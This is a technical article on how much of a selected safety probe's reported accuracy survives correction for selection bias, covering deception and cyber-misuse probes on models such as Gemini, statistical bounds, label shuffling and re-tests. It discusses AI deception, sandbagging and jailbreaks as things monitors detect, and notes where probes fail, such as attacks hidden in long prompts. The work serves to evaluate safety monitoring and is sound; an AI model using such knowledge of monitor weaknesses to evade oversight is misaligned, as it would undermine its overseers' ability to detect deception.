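# How much of a selected safety probe's accuracy survives correction for selection

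## What a selected safety probe is and what its accuracy score measures

A safety probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a language model's internal activations and outputs a score for some property relevant to safety, such as deception, an invented fact in an answer (a hallucination), or a user's request for help with a cyberattack. Probes add little computation because the model already computes its activations when it produces text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google runs on Gemini to catch cyber misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that scores each token as Reflection AI's model Beam produces it.

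Builders of probes rarely train just one. They search through thousands of internal features, or through several layers, prompts and random seeds, and keep the candidate with the best score, which is the selected probe. If they report that same score, it is too high on average, because the top candidate is more likely to be one that happened to do well on the examples used in the search. Statisticians call the excess "selection bias", or the "winner's curse" in the case of the top-ranked candidate. How much accuracy remains after correction depends on what the builders searched through, how they measured success, and which data they used for the search and for the measurement.

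### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The weights usually come from logistic regression on labelled examples.

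The individual numbers in an activation vector mean little on their own, since one number typically takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the vector in more readable terms. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₘ and approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

with nearly all the z values equal to zero. The full list is the dictionary. Each entry is a feature, also called a latent, and zᵢ is the activation value of feature i on that token.

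SAE dictionaries are large. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 131,072 features, about 30 of which are active on a given token. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) uses one trained at OpenAI with 512,000. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of SAEs for seven Qwen models, has separate dictionaries for every layer, each with 32,000 to 128,000 features. The dictionaries for Qwen3-8B alone contain more than two million features, and some of these will correlate with the label by chance in any given set of examples.

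Researchers disagree about whether dictionaries make better probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found no consistent advantage for SAE probes. Tillman and Mossing got results more favourable to them on moderation and hallucination data. Either way, a dictionary multiplies the number of candidates to select from.

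### One pipeline, from labelled prompts to a score

The harassment detector that Tillman and Mossing built follows the usual sequence. They started with 2,610 passages hand-labelled by experts and put 80% into a training set and 20% into a test set (149 harassing passages and 373 harmless ones). They ran the passages through a version of ChatGPT-4o, recorded the activations about three quarters of the way through the model's layers, and encoded them with the SAE. Because a passage has many tokens, they kept only each feature's largest value in the passage. They then ranked the features by how much their values differed between harassing and harmless training passages, kept the top 1,000, fitted a logistic regression to those, and computed an accuracy score, the AUROC, on the test passages. For harassment, as few as ten features gave competitive results when training data were plentiful.

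Kantamneni and colleagues follow much the same order, but they use only the last token of each prompt and keep 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of up to a million.

Most candidates drop out at the ranking step. The common rules are these:

- Difference of class means: compute dᵢ = |mean of zᵢ over positive examples − mean of zᵢ over negative examples| and keep the features with the largest dᵢ.
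- Mutual information: compute I(zᵢ; y) = Σ p(zᵢ, y) log₂( p(zᵢ, y) / (p(zᵢ) p(y)) ), the number of bits that the feature's value gives about the label y.
- Single-feature AUROC: treat the feature's value as if it were the whole probe, and compute its AUROC.
- L1-penalised regression: fit many features at once with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, and keep the rest.

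The difference of means is simple, but Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that features do not share a common scale, so the rule can rank a feature with large values above one that separates the classes better. They used it anyway because they kept 1,024 features, and earlier work had found that rescaling helps only when fewer than about 32 are kept. *Qwen-Scope* avoids the problem by subtracting the share of clean texts on which a feature is active from the share of toxic texts on which it is active. The Qwen team ranked features on 4,000 texts per language and tested on 1,000 others.

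*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a hallucination detector for systems that answer from retrieved documents. RAGLens takes each feature's maximum over the answer, ranks the features by estimated mutual information with the hallucination label, and fits an additive model, which is a sum of one fitted curve per feature, to the top ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 on two benchmarks and two Llama 2 models. Like the absolute difference of means, mutual information ignores direction, so a chance difference between the classes raises a feature's score whichever class has the higher values.

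The other two rules are often used as one step in a larger procedure. *PEAK* (2026), a method for removing concepts from image generators, uses single-feature AUROC to check features that another rule has already picked. *A is for Absorption* (2024) includes a test that selects the latent with the highest positive weight in an L1-penalised probe. Chen and colleagues first cut their dictionary to 100 features by estimating how far each one pushes the model from the correct answer towards the wrong one, then fitted an L1-penalised regression. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses the simplest search, fitting a separate one-feature classifier to every latent and recording the best result. Some researchers look for individual "hallucination neurons" instead of dictionary features.

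### Choices that widen the search

The number of features understates how many options builders search, because they also choose a layer, a way of pooling tokens, a training prompt, a random seed and a threshold. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, each from a pair of prompts that told the model to act honestly or deceptively. The choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, against 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. A repeat on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0% for the prompt. Trying fifty prompts on one layer therefore risks more selection bias than trying one prompt on three layers.

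Changing the pooling method can change the probe without changing its score much. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted two harmful-prompt directions to the same layer, one from the maximum over tokens and one from the last token. The directions were 73 degrees apart, yet both detected harmful prompts well. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer with the highest AUROC on 100 validation prompts. The effect of pooling also depends on the probe's inputs. Tillman and Mossing found that taking the maximum over tokens helps SAE probes but hurts probes on raw activations.

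Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. This lowered weighted test error by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed, while the best architecture lowered it by 0.039 compared with a plain linear probe. The best seed on the test data often did much better there than the one they chose. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the seeds, because the validation and test sets contain different kinds of data. But a builder who picked the seed by its test score would have reported the whole gap as accuracy.

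### What AUROC measures

AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a probe gives three harassing passages scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless passages scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a harassing passage with a harmless one. The harassing passage scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe gives 1.

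AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because calculating it requires no threshold, but an operator has to choose one. In the example, a threshold of 0.65 raises no false alarms and catches two of the three harassing passages, while a threshold of 0.35 catches all three but also flags a harmless one. Most real traffic is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would flag 10,000 of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore compares its probes at a setting that refuses only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds with a formula that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

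For this reason, researchers also judge a monitor by its detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which can differ widely between probes with similar AUROCs. Llorente-Saguer averaged three kinds of harmful-prompt probe over 12 small models and also tested a public safety classifier. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, a probe for false statements caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate but only a third as many at 1%.

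| Detector | Source | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for AUROC | Llorente-Saguer | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of class means | Llorente-Saguer | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle-based probe | Llorente-Saguer | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| 9-billion-parameter safety classifier | Llorente-Saguer | 0.94 | 30% |
| Probe for false statements by agents | *AgentDecept* | 0.979 | 18.9% |

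AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate depends on where the highest-scoring 1% of harmless examples lie. Two methods can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures. On a set of isolated cybersecurity requests, the probe that Alfano and colleagues built had the highest AUROC of six methods, but three language models that judged the text directly did better at false-alarm rates below 10%.

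Low false-alarm rates are also hard to estimate precisely. With 373 harmless test passages, the 1% threshold depends on about four of them. A threshold's false-alarm rate can also change on data other than the set used to choose it. Alfano and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless validation conversations. With that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful test segments, and it flagged 5.44% of harmless test conversations and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Their 1% threshold flagged 2% of harmless requests in the cybersecurity set.

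### Why a score may fall later

Suppose a team reports an AUROC of 0.90 and someone later measures less. The drop can come from sampling noise, from selection bias or from distribution shift, and each has a different remedy. It helps to split it in two:

reported score − score in use = (reported score − true score on the original kind of data) + (true score on the original kind of data − score in use)

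For a probe that the team fixed in advance, the first bracket contains only sampling noise, which averages zero. This noise arises because the test set is finite, and a different draw of examples would have given a slightly different score. If the true AUROC is 0.90, the standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.018 on a test set the size of the harassment one, so scores of 0.87 and 0.93 would both be unsurprising. Larger test sets reduce the noise.

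Choosing a probe for its high score introduces selection bias. Each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and picking the highest score favours candidates with positive errors, so the chosen probe's score is too high on average. The size of this bias depends on the number of candidates and the amount of data. The bias arises only when the team chooses and scores the probe on the same data. Ranking 512,000 features on training passages does not inflate a score on untouched test passages, but picking the layer by test AUROC does. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that taking the best of many SAE probes by test score could make SAEs look better than they are, so they chose among methods by validation AUROC and reported test AUROC. They did narrow their list of SAEs by average test score, but this probably added little bias because the average covered all 113 tasks.

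Natarajan and colleagues report both kinds of figure. A single deception probe that they chose on held-out examples beat the standard one by an average of 0.032 AUROC across ten datasets. When they instead picked the best probe for each dataset by its score on that dataset, the gain was 0.108. They rightly present the larger number as an upper limit, since it reflects both the real benefit of matching a probe to a type of deception and luck in the selection.

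The second bracket reflects distribution shift, which occurs when the data a probe sees in use differ from the data used to develop it. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. Testing on fresh short prompts would not have revealed this failure, even with careful correction for selection.

The surviving share measures the loss from selection bias alone:

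surviving share = (corrected AUROC − 0.5) / (originally reported AUROC − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 removes the part of the score that guessing would achieve. If a reported AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.86 after correction, the surviving share is 0.36/0.40, or 90%. The same loss of 0.04 from a reported 0.65 leaves only 73%. The corrected AUROC has to refer to the same kind of data as the original, otherwise the share would also reflect distribution shift. It also has to come from enough fresh data, or a good enough statistical estimate, that sampling noise does not obscure the difference. With a small re-test, the share can even exceed 100%.

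A monitor's detection rate may fall even when the surviving share of its accuracy is high. If AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.975, the surviving share would be 98.5%, but the two probes with those average AUROCs in Llorente-Saguer's comparison differ by nine percentage points in detection rate at 1% false alarms.

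## Why the best of many features scores higher than it deserves

Suppose a feature carries no information about the label. Its true AUROC is 0.5, but on a finite set of examples its measured AUROC will be somewhat above or below that. A builder who scores thousands of such features and keeps the one furthest from 0.5 will end up with what looks like a working detector.

### The noise in a single score

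With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, AUROC is an average over n₁n₀ pairs, each of which counts as 1 if the positive example scores higher and 0 otherwise. For a useless feature each pair is a coin flip, with variance 1/4. Pairs that share an example are not independent, because a positive example that happens to have a high value wins most of its comparisons. Of three unrelated values, each is the highest with probability 1/3, so two pairs that share an example both count as 1 with probability 1/3, where independent pairs would do so with probability 1/4. That gives them a covariance of 1/12. Adding everything up,

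variance = [1/4 + (n₀ − 1)/12 + (n₁ − 1)/12] / (n₁n₀) = (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)

and the standard error is the square root. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) gives the same formula and adds that the scores follow a normal curve closely when the test set is large. The standard error is 0.058 with 50 examples per class and 0.013 with 1,000 per class. On a test set the size of Tillman and Mossing's harassment set, it is 0.028. The formula holds only for useless features. The noise shrinks as the true AUROC approaches 1.

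### The best of 32,768 useless features

The largest of m noisy scores grows with m, but slowly. A normal curve falls off roughly as exp(−z²/2), so among m scores about one should lie beyond the point where m·exp(−z²/2) = 1, which is z = √(2 ln m) standard errors. A short proof in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) turns this into an upper limit. Let M be the largest of m normal errors with standard deviation σ. For any positive t, exp(t·E[M]) is at most the expected value of exp(tM), which is at most the sum of the m separate expectations, m·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives

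E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln m)

The proof never uses independence, so the limit also holds for correlated features.

For realistic numbers of candidates the limit is somewhat too high. For independent scores, *Maxima of log-correlated fields* (2021) gives a corrected location for the maximum,

b = √(2 ln m) − (ln ln m + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln m))

and the average maximum lies about 0.58/√(2 ln m) above b. When m is small, even this is rough, and it is better to compute the average numerically. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 standard errors for the best of four candidates, where √(2 ln m) would give 1.67.

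Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 features, all useless and independent of one another. A feature can signal deception by being either higher or lower on deceptive text, so a builder who accepts both directions has 65,536 candidates. Then √(2 ln m) is 4.71, b is 4.19, and the average maximum is about 4.3 standard errors. The best feature should score about 0.5 + 4.3 × 0.058 = 0.75 with 50 examples per class, and about 0.5 + 4.3 × 0.013 = 0.56 with 1,000 per class.

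We can check the first figure by counting features. A normal score lies more than 4.3 standard errors from its mean, in either direction, about 17 times in a million, so the expected number that extreme among 32,768 features is 0.56, which is about right for a typical maximum. By the same calculation, between 15 and 20 useless features would reach 0.70. With only 50 examples per class, the true distribution has slightly thinner tails than the normal curve, which lowers the 0.75 by less than 0.01.

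The same calculation for other sizes gives these average best scores, counting both directions:

| Useless features searched | 50 per class | 200 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 32,768 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Increasing the number of features from a hundred to a million less than doubles the best score's excess over 0.5, while increasing the examples per class from 50 to 1,000 cuts it by a factor of 4.5. A large dictionary is therefore much less of a problem than a small labelled set. None of these features detects anything, so the share that survives correction is zero in every cell.

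### Correlated features and rare features

Features in a real dictionary are not independent. Several may respond to the same topic, so if the positive examples happen to contain an excess of that topic, all their scores rise together. Suppose every pair of scores has correlation ρ. Each error then has a shared part and a private part. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) shows that, in this case, the maximum equals the shared part plus √(1 − ρ) times the maximum of independent errors. The shared part averages zero, so with 32,768 features, one fixed direction and ρ = 0.5, the average maximum falls from 4.1 standard errors to 2.9.

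About 350 independent candidates would give the same 2.9, so 350 is the effective number of candidates in that search. This number is hard to work out in advance because real correlations are uneven. But the maximum grows so slowly with the number of candidates that even a large error in the effective number changes the answer little. With 50 examples per class, going from 32,768 candidates to 350 lowers the expected best score only from 0.74 to 0.67.

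Sparsity reduces the effective number further. In the dictionary of 131,072 features that Chen and colleagues used, about 30 are active on a given token. Recording one token from each of 100 prompts gives about 3,000 non-zero values, so at most about 3,000 features can score anything other than 0.5. The rest are zero on every example, so all their pairs are ties. Taking each feature's maximum over a passage makes more features active, which raises the effective number.

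Ties also keep a rare feature's AUROC close to 0.5. A binary feature that is active on a fraction a of the positive examples and b of the negative ones has an AUROC of 0.5 + (a − b)/2. In a set of 50 positive and 50 negative passages, a feature active on five passages, all of them positive, scores only 0.55. A search by AUROC therefore seldom selects a rare feature, but a search that rewards precision can easily select one. A useless feature that is active on five of these 100 passages has a 2.8% chance of being active only on positive ones, so about 280 out of 10,000 such features would have perfect precision on this set by chance.

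Discarding rare features would lose real ones. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested the 512 most active features of a 32,768-feature dictionary for a link to the sentiment of film reviews. The top ten included one active on 74% of inputs and, in third place, one active on 5%.

### When the winner deserves its place

Most searches include some features that do detect the property, and this changes the size of the bias. Hu and Tang model each candidate's true value as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, to which measurement adds noise with standard deviation e. If the noise is independent between candidates, the winner's measured score exceeds its true value on average by

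bias = (1 − h²) · √(s² + e²) · κ, where h² = s² / (s² + e²)

and κ is the average maximum of m standard normal draws, or 4.3 in the example above. If all candidates are equally good, s is zero and the bias is the full κ·e. If true differences are much larger than the noise, h² is close to 1 and the bias nearly disappears.

Suppose that the true AUROCs of the 32,768 features are spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 50 examples per class, the best-scoring feature has an average measured AUROC of 0.83 and an average true AUROC of 0.64. With 1,000 examples per class, these averages are 0.72 and 0.71. The smaller data set therefore gives a higher score but a worse feature. In this model the expected surviving share is h², which is 43% in the first case and 94% in the second. It does not depend on the number of features, because a larger dictionary increases the true part and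 the chance part of the best feature's margin above 0.5 in the same proportion.

Hu and Tang tested their model on loops in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of items. For the first accepted rewrites, the model predicted average overstatements of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 percentage points with 16, 64 and 256 items, and the observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points. Using a normal distribution also made scores look more reliable than they were when a few true effects were extreme.

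That limitation matters for dictionaries, where most features are probably useless for a given property and a few may be strong. A dictionary might have 32,767 useless features and one real one, again with 50 examples per class. If the real feature has a true AUROC of 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.03, the useless ones will almost never score higher, so the real feature's score carries almost no bias from selection. If its true AUROC is 0.70, the best useless feature, at about 0.75, scores higher roughly four times in five.

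The same pattern appears with only two candidates. If their scores have independent noise e, the average bias is 0.56e when they are equally good and 0.06e when one is better by 3e. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that test versions of a product and launch the best one. In its simulations, the uncorrected score did best when the versions differed widely. The paper also separates the overstatement of the winner's score from the loss caused by picking the wrong candidate. In the example where one feature has a true AUROC of 0.70, the builder usually suffers both, reporting 0.75 for a feature whose true AUROC is 0.50 and passing over the better one.

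### Layers, prompts, seeds and thresholds

When a search varies several choices, each combination is a candidate. Searching a 32,768-feature dictionary at each of 36 layers gives about 1.2 million candidate features. If all the features were useless and independent, the expected best AUROC with 50 examples per class would rise from 0.75 for one layer to 0.79 for all 36. The real increase would be smaller because neighbouring layers carry much the same information.

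Choosing between finished probes is different because they usually all work to some extent. They are all scored on the same test examples, so an unusually easy test set raises every score without affecting the ranking. Only the noise specific to each candidate causes selection bias. In Hu and Tang's data, this noise accounted for 44 to 60% of the noise variance in a candidate's measured gain.

Candidates that differ only in random seed are nearly equally good, so most of the winner's lead is luck. Prompts can differ a great deal in true quality, as they did for Natarajan and colleagues, so more of the lead is likely to be real. Long searches over prompts on a few examples still greatly inflate the winner's score. In Hu and Tang's loops, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the items used for selection than on fresh items when selection used 16 items, and 1 to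 5 points higher when it used 256.

Layers fall somewhere in between. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studied probes for social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT. Using the best layer instead of the last one raised AUROC by 0.9 to 6.0 points (on a scale of 100), and the best depth varied between models. If the same examples are used both to rank the layers and to measure the gain, some of the gain is luck. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using only the training data to choose among 32 layers.

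The builder also chooses a threshold, and the detection rate at that threshold is much noisier than AUROC. Even with 1,000 harmless examples, the threshold for 1% false alarms depends on only about ten of them. Suppose the probe's scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in each class, and the true AUROC is 0.975. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is then 67%. With 1,000 examples per class, the standard error is below 0.004 for the AUROC and about 4.5 percentage points for the detection rate, nearly all of it from uncertainty in the threshold. If a builder picks the best of 20 equally good probes with independent noise, the AUROC will be too high by less than 0.01 and the detection rate by about 8 points.

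The detection rate can also be much less certain than the AUROC at less extreme thresholds. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) used wrist-movement records to tell 23 patients with depression from 32 healthy people. The AUROC was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 0.98. The detection rate was 74%, with an interval from 57% to 91%, which doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing the threshold.

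### Running the search on shuffled labels

The formulas above need an effective number of candidates that nobody knows. Label shuffling measures the result directly. The builder keeps all the activations, reassigns the labels at random, reruns the entire search, and records the score that the search would have reported. After B repetitions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

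Shuffling destroys any link between features and labels but preserves the correlations between features, the ties, and the number of examples per class.

The rerun has to include every step that used the labels. Alve simulated studies with 40 participants and no real effect, chose the best of several classifiers, and tested the winner at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. When Alve refitted only the winning classifier on shuffled labels, the test wrongly found an effect in 24% of studies with eight candidates. When Alve repeated the whole search on shuffled labels, the rate was 4%. Both rates are approximate because each comes from at most 30 simulated studies, but the difference between them is in the direction the theory predicts.

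Shuffling also has to preserve the structure of the data. Alve's participants each contributed many records with the same label, and treating the records as independent gave false positives in 70 to 80% of simulations without an effect. Scoring a probe on every token of a conversation creates the same problem, so the shuffle should move whole conversations. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes a protein model, shuffles labels only within each protein to preserve that protein's share of positives. It applies the same shuffle at every layer to preserve the correlation between layers.

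Single features require little computation. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing genetic sequences, ranks each feature's values once, then gets the rank sums for every feature and all 100,000 shuffles from one matrix multiplication. A rank sum converts directly into an AUROC. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a similar shortcut for linear probes fitted by least squares. The shortcut does not work for logistic regression, where each shuffle requires a new fit.

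Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran such a test on a dictionary of about 32,000 features. They compared a small Qwen model's philosophically worded answers to introspective questions with its answers to requests for recipes and car advice. In each of 200 shuffles, they recorded only the largest difference in mean activation across all features, so the resulting baseline already accounts for the number of features searched.

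A respectable score can still fail a comparison with shuffled labels. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a probe on brain recordings distinguished two kinds of dementia with an AUROC of 0.67. Shuffled labels gave a mean AUROC of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and about one shuffle in ten did as well as the real labels.

### Why the shuffled score is not a correction

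Subtracting the excess found with shuffled labels can overcorrect the score of a strong feature. Shuffling makes all candidates equally useless, which is the situation in which luck matters most. With the real labels, a strong feature wins because it is strong, and its own error may be close to zero. If the best feature scores 0.75 with shuffled labels and 0.90 with the real ones, subtracting the 0.25 excess over the chance level of 0.50 gives a corrected AUROC of 0.65. The feature with a true AUROC of 0.90 needed almost no correction.

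In Hu and Tang's model, the excess on shuffled labels is κ·e and the actual bias is that excess multiplied by √(1 − h²), so subtracting the full excess overcorrects. In the earlier example with 1,000 examples per class, the best feature's reported AUROC was 0.72 and its true AUROC was 0.71. Shuffled labels would give 0.56, and subtracting the excess of 0.06 would leave 0.67, a correction four times too large.

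Real data lead to the same conclusion. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) tried 124 variants of standard classifiers on gene-expression data from tumours and healthy tissue. With shuffled labels, the lowest error rate was typically 31% for colon cancer and 41% for prostate cancer. The typical variant had an error rate of 52% on the shuffled prostate labels, so picking the best one lowered the error rate by 11 points. On the real prostate labels, the best variant had an error rate of 6%. Adding 11 points would give 17%, which is worse than most of the variants they tried. They did not make this adjustment, but recommended reporting the lowest error rates on shuffled and real labels side by side, for example by saying that gene data reduced the lowest achievable error for colon cancer from 31% to 11%.

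Shuffling therefore tests whether a search found any signal at all, but it cannot measure how much of the winner's score is real. *SeqMaestro* reports a similar limit for models that use many features at once, where shuffled labels give valid p-values for the features' importances only if no feature carries any signal.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Using analysis methods that were common at the time, they found spots in the brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of language models has the same weakness, and that researchers should test their methods on systems known to contain nothing of interest.

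Its main example is a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between sentiment and components of its activations at every layer. Many passed the usual 5% significance level. These correlations come from selection alone, and a standard correction for multiple tests should remove them. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance under cross-validation, because random layers still pass along information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" reveal sentiment.

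Shuffled labels would not reveal the second problem, because the link between words and labels is real. The paper therefore recommends random networks as a further control. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Twenty random copies or shuffles are enough to allow a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21.

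How much this matters depends on the claim. A researcher who says that a model represents sentiment internally needs to beat the random network. An operator who only wants to catch harmful requests may not care whether a probe relies on the model's understanding or on the words in the prompt, as long as it keeps working, so the shuffled labels are the more relevant control for that purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that a test of usefulness can also produce a spurious result if it lacks a baseline or a measure of uncertainty.

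## What re-tests of existing safety probes show

The size of selection bias depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates really differ, and for real safety probes researchers have to estimate both from data. The best evidence comes from cases where researchers scored a chosen probe again. No published study seems to have taken a deployed safety probe, repeated the whole search behind it and measured the winner on fresh data. Existing re-tests each isolate one choice, such as the training prompt, the random seed, the layer or the set of neurons.

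### Deception: choosing among prompts

Across their ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers, Natarajan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.689 for the standard probe, 0.721 for the single probe they chose using held-out examples, and 0.797 for the best probe on each dataset. The gap of 0.076 between the last two could reflect real differences between types of lie, since a probe trained on the right type should do better, or it could be luck.

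The figure of 0.721 should contain little selection bias, because that probe was chosen using 25 honest and 25 deceptive answers from each of three datasets, and none of those answers were used for testing.

The figure of 0.797 comes from a search over 23 prompts on the test data itself. Sixteen of the prompts describe types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and seven are controls, such as joking. If all 23 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best one would score 1.93 standard errors too high on average. For the five datasets with published scores for both probes, this gives the following limits:

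| Dataset | Honest / deceptive answers | Standard probe | Best of 23 | Gain | Limit on average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 163 / 397 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| MASK disinformation | 31 / 94 | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 | 0.05 |
| Sandbagging | 74 / 127 | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 | 0.07 |
| MASK doubling down | 84 / 125 | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 | 0.07 |
| MASK known facts | 84 / 125 | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 | 0.07 |

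MASK is a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie, and sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The other five datasets must average about 0.80 to produce the overall mean. Across all ten, the limit is 0.06 or 0.07, depending on how one reads the class counts of one dataset, which do not add up to its stated total. In the worst case, luck would account for most of the 0.076 gap, and 77% of the 0.797 would survive.

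The real bias is probably much smaller, because the probes differ in quality. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, chose the best of the 16 deception probes on one half, and checked its rank on the other. Over ten repetitions, the chosen probe ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, and in the top three in 67%. The rankings on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.69.

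This correlation gives a rough estimate of h², the fraction of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. Let the true scores have variance s², and let a full dataset add noise with variance e². Half a dataset then adds 2e², so the correlation between halves is r = s² / (s² + 2e²). Rearranging gives

h² = s² / (s² + e²) = 2r / (1 + r)

which is 0.82 when r is 0.69. In Hu and Tang's model, the bias is the worst-case figure multiplied by √(1 − h²), or 0.43 here, which comes to a little under 0.03. Shared errors would lower it further, perhaps to 0.02, since all the probes score the same answers and six of the prompts gave probes whose scores correlate at 0.84 to 0.97. On this estimate, about 0.05 of the 0.076 gap reflects real variety among types of deception, and 90 to 93% of the 0.797 survives.

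The correlation varies widely between datasets. On Instructed Deception, the same probe won all ten times and the rankings correlated at 0.99. On MASK doubling down, the correlation was only 0.20, which implies an h² of 0.33 and a bias of about 0.05 in a gain of 0.162. The published results of the split-half test are ranks. Each winner's AUROC on the second half would have measured the selection bias directly, without a model.

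Two of the headline results are weaker evidence than they look. The first is that every dataset had a probe that beat the standard one. If all the probes were equally good and independent, the best of 23 would still beat the standard probe on all ten datasets about two times in three. The second is the total gain, nearly a third of which comes from MASK known facts. The standard probe scored 0.374 on that dataset, far enough below 0.5 to mean that it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.626.

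Natarajan and colleagues also ran a test in which the deception type determined the probe, so nobody picked it by its score. They had a language model generate a separate dataset for each of the 16 deception types, with wording that differed from the training prompts, and tested the matching probe on each. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on eight, where chance would give about three. On evasion, hoax and forgery it scored at least 0.989, though many other probes also did well on those datasets. These results support the idea that matching a probe to a type of deception helps, but they do not show that an operator could reach 0.797 on the original ten datasets, where the type of deception is less clear-cut.

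### Cyber misuse: choosing among seeds and architectures

The effect of choosing a probe by test score is clearer for the Gemini probes, because Kramár and colleagues published results for ten architectures with seeds chosen on validation data and with seeds chosen by test loss. Choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data cut test loss by 0.008 on average, but the median cut was only 0.003, and for one architecture the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median one. Choosing the seed with the lowest test loss would have cut the loss by 0.021 on average, more than twice as much.

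Part of the difference comes from the test data, which contain very long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that the validation data lack. The difference also depends heavily on the probe's architecture. For the plain linear probe, the median seed had a test loss of 0.064, the chosen seed 0.062 and the best seed on the test data 0.061. The seed matters little for a linear probe because the starting point hardly affects the result of training.

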